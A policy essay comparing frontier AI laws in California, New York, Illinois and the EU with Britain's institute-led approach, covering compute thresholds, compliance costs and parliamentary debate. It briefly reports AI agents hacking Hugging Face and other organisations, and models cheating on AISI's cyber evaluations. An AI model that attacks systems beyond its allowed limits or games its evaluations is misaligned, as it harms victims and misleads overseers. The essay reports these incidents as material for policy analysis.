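Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His department was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

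California's strongest action against a frontier developer so far relies at least partly on laws that long predate frontier AI. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because unfair competition law also covers conduct that breaks other statutes. But the older laws let the state ask for an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

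### Can a company comply with a weak framework?

The main objection to the state approach is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one company promises to run a laboratory trial with novices before it releases any model that might help someone make a pathogen, while another promises only to consider the available evidence. If both skip the trial and release equally dangerous models, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. Lawyers might therefore advise companies to promise as little as possible.

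The two OpenAI disputes fit this pattern. The company could defend itself in February because the wording was ambiguous, but got into trouble in September over a precise promise about risk tiers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out to Fortune that SB 53 lets companies write whatever rules they like and only requires them to follow those rules.

Illinois's audits confirm only that companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a company with a vague framework could pass. ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and checking whether the framework is adequate. It wants the federal government to set minimum standards so that both can be checked. New York's new office could demand more disclosure, but the RAISE Act doesn't set a minimum level of safety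 for it to enforce.

Defenders of the state laws reply that even a weak framework is public, so journalists, customers and rivals can compare it with stronger ones and ask why it promises less. Legislators can then turn the best promises into requirements for everyone. California's lawmakers also noted that when reporting was voluntary, some developers reported much less than others. SB 53 stops large developers from publishing nothing.

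There is good evidence that publication helps outsiders catch a company that breaks a promise. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by comparing one public document with three others, without access to OpenAI's models or staff. Before SB 53, it could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise but not the law.

It is more doubtful that publishing a framework deters a company from weakening it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for almost two months. Even if the promise had been part of the company's legally required framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. The company drew heavy criticism but still listed its shares nine months later. The law does make it risky to break a promise that is still in the framework, which matters when a company is rushing to release a model,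 but a company that expects to break a promise can change it first.

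## Is binding law too slow, too early or too costly?

SB 53 leaves companies free to promise less because California's lawmakers let them write their own rules. A legislature could instead write the rules itself, and those rules would apply even to companies that would never volunteer. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but still has to meet the AI Act's safety duties. A law also puts the same burden on every competitor, so a lab that runs a slow, expensive test doesn't fall behind one that skips it.

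Binding law also has democratic authority. The public should decide how much risk of a catastrophe people have to bear, and voters can replace a legislator but not a company's board. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), the Governor of California's office recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers. ARI argues that if companies define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards".

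Passing a law doesn't guarantee any of this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. But a voluntary scheme can't bind an unwilling company, so the case for legislation still holds unless the law arrives too late, requires the wrong things, costs too much or misses the developers that matter.

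### How long does a law take?

A law's technical assumptions may be out of date by the time it passes. Caputo warned of this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025). Governments were preparing frontier AI laws on the assumption that progress came from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But companies were already turning to "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by doing more computation when someone uses them.

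Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four capability measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the length of task a leading model can complete was doubling about every five months. At that pace, it would double more than twelve times between the proposal of the AI Act and the day its rules for models became enforceable.

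| Measure | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Proposed April 2021 | Duties began August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Proposed April 2021 | Enforceable August 2026 | 63 months |
| California SB 53 | Became a transparency bill July 2025 | In force January 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Illinois SB 315, outside audits | Signed July 2026 | Required from January 2028 | 18 months |
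| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Signed May 2024 | Frameworks due February 2025 | Under 9 months |

The European figure is a little unfair because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Even counting from then, the process was slow, as the duties took 32 months to apply and enforcement took 44 months to begin.

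California was much faster. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the expanded SB 53 on July 9, 2025, and Newsom signed it less than twelve weeks later. But the law mostly asked large developers to publish and follow plans that several of them already had. More demanding proposals have taken far longer. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. Two years later he signed an order that revived parts of it, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations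 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even if he succeeds, California will get its shutdown power about three years after lawmakers first took up the idea.

A legislature can act in months when it asks little of companies, but may need years when it asks them to stop doing something. Similarly, companies signed the voluntary Bletchley and Seoul promises within days but were slower to keep the demanding ones.

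A law can also work quickly once it exists. ARI proposes a federal emergency power to halt a dangerous model immediately. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. General duties also stay useful longer than technical ones, as California's use of much older laws against OpenAI suggests.

### Can a law rest on immature tests?

In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint position paper by people from industry, academia and civil society, advised the British government not to rush its planned AI bill. It argued that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how best to evaluate models, so nobody could be sure which legal requirements would help. If a legislature picks the wrong test, companies will work to pass it, and good scores will falsely reassure people. Reason Foundation's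 *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes the related argument that SB 53 is right to be modest because the field still has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour.

The science has not caught up since. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results, and AISI caught models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Even companies that want a law struggle to draft one. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said some of the company's ideas are so new that it is still working out whether policy language can express them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand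 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

This evidence also undermines the case for waiting. In the two years between the British paper and METR's report, models improved faster than the tests did. If a government waits for settled science, that gap may widen. Ziosi and co-authors call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench bad policy and acting late can leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a partial solution, since it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later.

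That is a sensible reason to pass a disclosure law early, but the law has to require the right evidence. SB 53's disclosure rules missed the attack on Hugging Face, which was probably the most informative safety failure of 2026.

How premature a law is depends on the duty it imposes. Companies can report stolen weights, protect whistleblowers and log what their agents do without being able to measure how much a model would help a novice work with a pathogen. A numerical limit on that help would require such a measurement, and a developer could reasonably challenge it in court. The Tony Blair Institute paper made much the same distinction, recommending binding risk-management and reporting duties for well-resourced developers and leaving expert bodies to settle the thresholds and evaluation metrics later. Its objection supports keeping particular tests out of a statute, but does little to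 justify omitting a duty to test.

### Who pays for compliance?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, has made the cost argument most prominently. In October 2026 he attacked a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he said that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge over smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

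The worry about smaller firms has some basis. If compliance takes 40 specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, the total is $20 million a year, or 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.2% for one that takes in $10 billion. "Eventually" is plausible too, because computation is getting cheaper. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $14 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. After five years at that rate, the same run would cost less than $4 million, which many start-ups could afford.

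Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small companies. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. Sacks's objection is stronger against the EU's 10^25 threshold, which is not based on revenue.

Good estimates of what compliance costs a frontier developer are hard to find. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures are for products such as recruitment software, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of evaluating a frontier model for several kinds of catastrophe.

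The evidence that regulation can delay releases is better. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months later than in the United States, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Apple held back some AI features from the EU, citing competition law, and Meta said it would not release a new multimodal model there because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Each decision left European users worse off, but all three came before the AI Act's duties for frontier models began, so they are weak evidence about the drawbacks of safety rules.

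The lack of a statute can also cause delays. ARI says the Trump administration has regularly blocked frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer can plan around a published rule much more easily than around an official's unpublished judgement.

The cost of a law also has to be weighed against the harm it might prevent. A rule that cost the industry $200 million a year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by two percentage points, or of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can estimate those reductions well, but for harms on that scale, even an expensive law that reduced the risk only slightly could be worth having.

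### What about foreign developers and downloadable models?

A national law may restrain the companies that obey it while everyone else downloads a similar model from abroad. If the government then restricts downloads, the restrictions can do more harm than the models would. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argued along these lines in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on models with openly published weights. Nvidia organised an open letter against the limits, and most of the industry supported it. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, and Masnick accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The companies' positions match their interests fairly closely, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic has never released an open model.

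A law can reach a foreign developer that wants customers. The threat of losing the EU market matters far more to a company with European revenue than to one that only posts model files online. Lawmakers could also put duties on websites that host models, cloud companies that run them and businesses that build products on them, but they can do almost nothing about a copy on a private computer.

A restriction on a domestic developer is useful before it publishes the weights, while a refusal can still prevent the release. The Tony Blair Institute paper called for a high standard of evidence for any such restriction, since open models had brought large benefits, but it acknowledged that the danger could grow as capabilities rose and training became cheaper.

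Open models trail leading closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so a law that covers only closed models does little more than give people a little time to fix software and prepare. This is a serious limit, but it also applies to company pledges and government institutes, which can't recall a published model either.

### A compute threshold goes out of date

The American and European laws both use training computation to determine which models they cover. Better training methods need less computation, so they gradually allow dangerous models to fall below a fixed threshold.

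Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens. They first compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family to see how much extra computation increases capability. Models in the same generation shared a training recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. On their scale, multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points of capability, while better methods added 0.297 points a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

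If the yearly gain is *g*, a capability that needs *C* FLOP today needs *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today:

| Yearly gain | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no gain) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

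Ho and colleagues called their estimate highly uncertain and gave a range from 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an older estimate of about threefold. At the central rate, a model with the same abilities would fall outside the three state laws almost immediately and below the EU's threshold in a little over a year.

Recent evidence suggests that this is already happening. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's model training in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set performance records. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this total includes reinforcement learning, which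 SB 53 also counts. A commenter there notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. If even one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law wouldn't require transparency reports for the models that used less.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens Sacks's argument, because it shows that some frontier models are within a factor of ten of the 10^25 threshold. Four days earlier, Sacks had objected that the threshold was too low, about a hundred times below leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27.

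Sacks is right, however, that more developers will cross any fixed threshold as they keep buying more computation, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also notes. A fixed threshold can cover too many companies and still miss dangerous models. Lawmakers would have to lower it every year to keep covering models with a particular dangerous capability, but raise it to keep the law confined to a few leading developers.

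### Ways to keep a law current

The simplest remedy is to let someone adjust the threshold. The European Commission can do this itself, while California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. The department's first report is due at the start of 2027. If lawmakers acted on it that year and the change took effect in January 2028, the new threshold would already be a year out of date, which at the central rate means it would be off by a factor of six. A statute could instead lower the threshold automatically each year and use a revenue test to spare small firms, but that test would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

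Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about. ARI wants a federal regulator to eventually adopt a capability-based definition, with CAISI's help. But under SB 53, the department should favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Capability tests do badly on all three because they are complex, developers must train the model first, and outsiders need access to check the results.

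OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan's data show that loss alone would make a poor legal threshold. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning improved the later ones. A cap on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of the finished model with measures of its ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI contributes to building its successors, and to have independent evaluators inside the labs.

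A law could use computation as an inexpensive first filter and save its heavier powers for models that prove dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill partly does this by combining the 10^25 computation threshold with a power to block models only if they threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The low threshold costs little if most companies above it have light duties. The blocking power is the weak point, because officials would have to predict a disaster of that size using tests that METR thinks are falling behind.

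Spending tests protect small companies but go out of date even faster. ARI would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. If methods improve sixfold and computation gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 7.8 annually. Matching a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two.

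Delegated rule-making covers more than the threshold. The legislature sets the duties, and a regulator fills in the tests, numbers and reporting formats, which it can revise without a new act. The drawback is that unelected officials, who may depend on companies for expertise, make choices that elected legislators would otherwise make, which weakens the democratic case for legislation. To limit this, ARI proposes listing the main risks in the statute and letting the regulator add risks but not remove any. Each new round of standards would also have to keep the public at least as safe as the last. Delegation with these limits is probably the best of the remedies, provided the regulator has enough skilled staff.

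ARI's plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A sunset clause makes legislators reconsider whether to keep the scheme, but nine years is far too long to wait before updating a technical number. At sixfold a year, efficiency would improve about ten-million-fold in that time. A shorter deadline would be risky too, because a deadlocked Congress could let the law lapse without deciding to repeal it.

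## Why has Britain relied on an institute rather than a law?

British ministers have accepted since 2023 that frontier AI will eventually need a law, but no government has introduced a bill. Their reasons for waiting have changed. In 2023 they argued that nobody understood the risks well enough to write good rules. By December 2026 they agreed that the risks were serious, but feared that Britain would lose access to the best models if it passed a law.

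### A law, but not yet

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its first plan for AI in a white paper in March 2023. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five principles in their own fields. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of AI* (2024) lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers gave the principles no legal force because they thought firm rules would burden companies and soon go out of date.

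This plan suited particular uses of AI better than the general-purpose models behind them. A medicines regulator can examine software that reads scans, but no British regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a pathogen. Sunak responded by setting up the taskforce that became AISI and hosting the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Viscount Camrose, a minister in his government, accepted that the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said much of the government's effort since then had gone into the institute and the summit, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

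Michelle Donelan, Sunak's science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would have to legislate eventually, but that "rushing to legislate will not help". According to the UK Parliament record of her evidence, she wanted the institute to fully understand the risks first. The white paper had envisaged a legal duty on regulators to take account of the five principles, but Donelan thought it would be peculiar to pass a one-clause bill for that duty alone when a broader bill would be needed later.

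The government then said it would legislate if existing measures were no longer adequate and it had found a targeted remedy, if it wasn't confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risk. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, compares these conditions to putting things off until tomorrow.

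These conditions were reasonable, and there was soon evidence that Britain had met the one about voluntary measures. Most of the developers that had promised AISI access at Bletchley were reportedly slow to provide it. MPs on the science committee raised this in their May report, and their chair, Greg Clark, urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed (Computer Weekly). Sunak lost the general election in July.

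### Labour promises a bill

Labour had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, it said it would seek suitable legislation but listed no bill for it.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, said he would legislate the following year to make companies' voluntary agreements binding and to make AISI independent of ministers. Companies had already accepted the content of those agreements, so Parliament would mainly have had to add consequences for breaking them and remove the Seoul clause that lets a company rewrite its promise.

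In January 2025 the government agreed with the science committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, over which the government was fighting the House of Lords. Like Donelan, Kyle had put off a small law in favour of a larger one, and he left the science department that September without introducing either.

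The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no frontier AI bill, and draft plans for compulsory testing lapsed. Ministers pointed to the institute instead. A week after the speech, a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

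In a Lords debate on June 4, one peer blamed the hesitation on fear of impeding growth, and said Britain pointed to Europe as an example of regulation damaging innovation (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Another supported a short law requiring existing regulators to follow agreed principles, much like the clause Donelan had declined to pass. That peer warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, which took years to agree (Parallel Parliament).

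Public opinion doesn't explain the delay. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm. The questions covered AI in general. People who want a law in principle may not care much when it arrives, so ministers could postpone it without losing much support.

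### What did Narayan promise in October 2026?

By September 2026, Andy Burnham was prime minister, and the science department, which had housed AISI, no longer existed. A larger business department had taken over science and innovation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attended cabinet and also worked from the Cabinet Office.

Narayan faced a harder question than his predecessors because AI agents had attacked real organisations over the summer. Chi Onwurah, who now chaired the science committee, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). When Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, wrote to ask about regulation, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".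 Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Narayan gave a fuller answer at Imperial College London on October 12. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government "won't look to law alone". Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that Britain needs institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws.

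The Factory Act of 1833 is a good example, but it doesn't support the case for an institute without powers. The Act let inspectors enter mills, question people and make rules, and gave them the powers of magistrates. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, but it can do none of those things unless a company agrees.

In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the measures that accompanied the speech vary widely in firmness.

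| Measure | Position on October 12, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Promised, after two pilots found and fixed over 1,000 |
| Prepare a response to major incidents involving AI agents | Work under way |
| Test the latest models at AISI | Under way, by agreement with developers |
| Require reports of serious incidents and near misses | To be considered |
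| Protect essential services from AI that evades human control | To be explored through the cyber bill |
| Support independent checks on developers' claims | Details to follow |

The government could carry out the first two itself, and developers had already agreed to the third. It left open the measures that might have required developers to do something new.

In a written statement the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that Britain couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. But he still only asked those companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. Sixteen companies had promised much the same thing at Seoul.

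### What might the cyber bill cover?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest Britain has to frontier AI legislation. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

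These duties mostly fall on organisations that an attacker might target. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to. A developer that ran its own data centre could be covered, though mainly for the security of the building and its computers. The main provisions would not require developers to test their models for hacking ability before release.

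An amendment the government tabled on October 19 could go further. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation, which they can make under an existing act.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, was much more alarmed. Smith interpreted the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

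Both descriptions may be accurate, since a broadly worded power can have a narrow purpose. If Smith's reading is right, the clause could provide part of the legal access that ministers have declined to seek in a frontier AI bill. But a power meant to prevent cyber incidents would not obviously cover a model that gives advice on pathogens. Nobody will know what developers must do until ministers write the secondary legislation.

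### The committee's ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case for going further. Byrne chairs the committee, and its other members are six Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The committee describes its first hearing, on October 13, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

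The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table compares them with rules that other governments have made.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | None; under the EU's Code, each developer proposes its own risk tiers |
| 2. No statutory power to get access to models | The EU's AI Office can demand access |
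| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | California's safety frameworks must cover risks from internal use |
| 5. No safety evidence required before release | The EU's Code requires a report to the AI Office |
| 6. No compulsory incident reporting | California has deadlines; New York's and Illinois's start in 2027 |
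| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model |
| 8. Too few safeguards for irreversible release | The EU's safety duties also cover open models that pose systemic risk |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | New EU product liability rules, due on December 9, 2026, cover software |
| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | California protects staff who work on catastrophic risks |

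Rules abroad at least partly address nine of the gaps, and British lawmakers could copy them. The first gap is not one of the nine, but a minister could begin to close it without any company's permission by stating how much help a model may give a novice who wants to make a pathogen. That help would be hard to measure, as the ambiguous laboratory trials have shown, but AISI would at least have an official limit to test against.

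Several of the other gaps depend on one another. A power to halt deployment is little use if officials can't examine the model or learn about an incident. It also comes too late once a developer has published the weights, which is the irreversible release described in the eighth gap. The committee was particularly worried about Chinese developers, whose open models are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control.

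Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a similar view on liability in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), said that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. It said responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

Byrne's committee also answered the argument that regulation would damage growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output a year. It argued that businesses and the public will not adopt AI they don't trust, so better safety rules should help Britain achieve these gains. This is plausible, but the figures estimate the benefits of AI rather than of a law, and many people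 already use AI without one.

### Five ways to close them

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought that Britain may need five approaches at once, because each has limits when pursued alone:

- **Targeted laws against known risks.** Britain has already banned the use of AI to create intimate images of people without their consent. Such laws are clear, but lawmakers have to identify the harm first.
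- **A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.** This could cover dangers that nobody had listed, though developers and courts would have to work out what it required.
- **A framework of digital rights.** People could seek protection and remedies, but compensation would be a poor answer to a catastrophe.
- **Criminal penalties for misuse.** These might deter a person who uses a model to attack a hospital. They would do nothing about an agent that attacked one without instructions.
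- **International cooperation and a convention.** Only this could bind developers outside Britain's reach, and it depends on their governments agreeing.

A duty to prevent harm would stop a developer from reducing its legal risk by promising less, which it can do under California's SB 53.

Britain already regulates workplace safety through a broad legal duty. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer facing prosecution has to prove it couldn't reasonably have done more. Parliament didn't need to specify the right guard for every machine, and the act still applies even though much of the machinery in use in 1974 has been replaced.

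Applying this to frontier AI would be harder. Factory inspectors can compare one guarded machine with thousands of others, but a court would have few examples of how a careful developer contains an agent that can do original security research. AISI's work on best practice could help supply a benchmark. Without one, developers wouldn't know what the duty required, and it would probably be easier to enforce after an accident than before one.

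### Burnham's answer

The government usually has two months to respond to a select committee, so its formal reply isn't due until January 2027. Burnham gave a first response on November 30, when Byrne questioned him at the Liaison Committee, which is made up of committee chairs. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI labs. Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the labs would accept them. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the labs had told him intervention was needed.

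The principles address several of the gaps the committee identified, but they are aims for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced domestic measures that day, including the cyber bill, a new AI cabinet committee and £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, but no frontier AI law.

Donelan had wanted the institute to understand the risks before Parliament acted, but the evidence that Burnham published with his announcement three years later makes it harder to justify waiting. In a letter quoted in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'* (Self, 2026), AISI's leaders told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become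 available once it is already under way", so full understanding might come too late.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

People who agree that Britain needs more legal powers still disagree about whether AISI should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. AISI already has the experts, and a new body would have to compete for the same small group. The small size of the EU's evaluation unit shows how hard it can be to recruit them.

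The Tony Blair Institute paper took the opposite view in 2024, arguing that AISI should not become a regulator. It too recommended that AISI be independent of ministers, but as a technical body that would improve evaluation methods, promote international standards and support outside assessments.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to give someone the power to act while protecting what makes AISI effective. It attributed AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and said Britain must strengthen both. It also concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. Those aims point towards keeping the regulator separate from AISI, so that companies stay candid with AISI and it can report a danger without having to decide what society should tolerate.

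This separation has a British precedent in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes to prevent future ones, and doesn't assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. But the law lets the investigators enter the site, take evidence and require people to answer questions, so they don't depend on an airline's goodwill.

Parliament could give AISI the right to test models without the power to fine their developers, though much of the argument over AISI treats access and punishment as a single power. AISI would still need a rule on what it could pass to the regulator. If it passed on everything, companies would be as guarded with AISI as with a regulator. But the regulator might never hear about the most dangerous models if AISI passed on nothing. One option would be to share only evidence of a severe risk that the developer had failed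 to fix.

### Is trusted access worth more than a law?

On December 6, 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He feared that a legal step could mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thought requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and said no country could pass such a law on its own. He added that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

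Constantin, citing a Guardian report, says officials also worry that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American models. That loss would affect the people who test the models, whereas Reynolds was worried about everyone in Britain who uses them.

Developers seem unlikely to withdraw from Britain completely. A developer that earned £500 million a year there would lose far more by leaving than by complying with a law that cost it £20 million a year. It is more likely to delay releases in Britain, and might launch each new model elsewhere first to avoid holding up its worldwide launch, as Google did with Bard. Hacking ability is improving so quickly that even a short delay could leave British organisations defending themselves with older models than their attackers had. Britain also has less bargaining power than the EU, whose economy is about five times as large.

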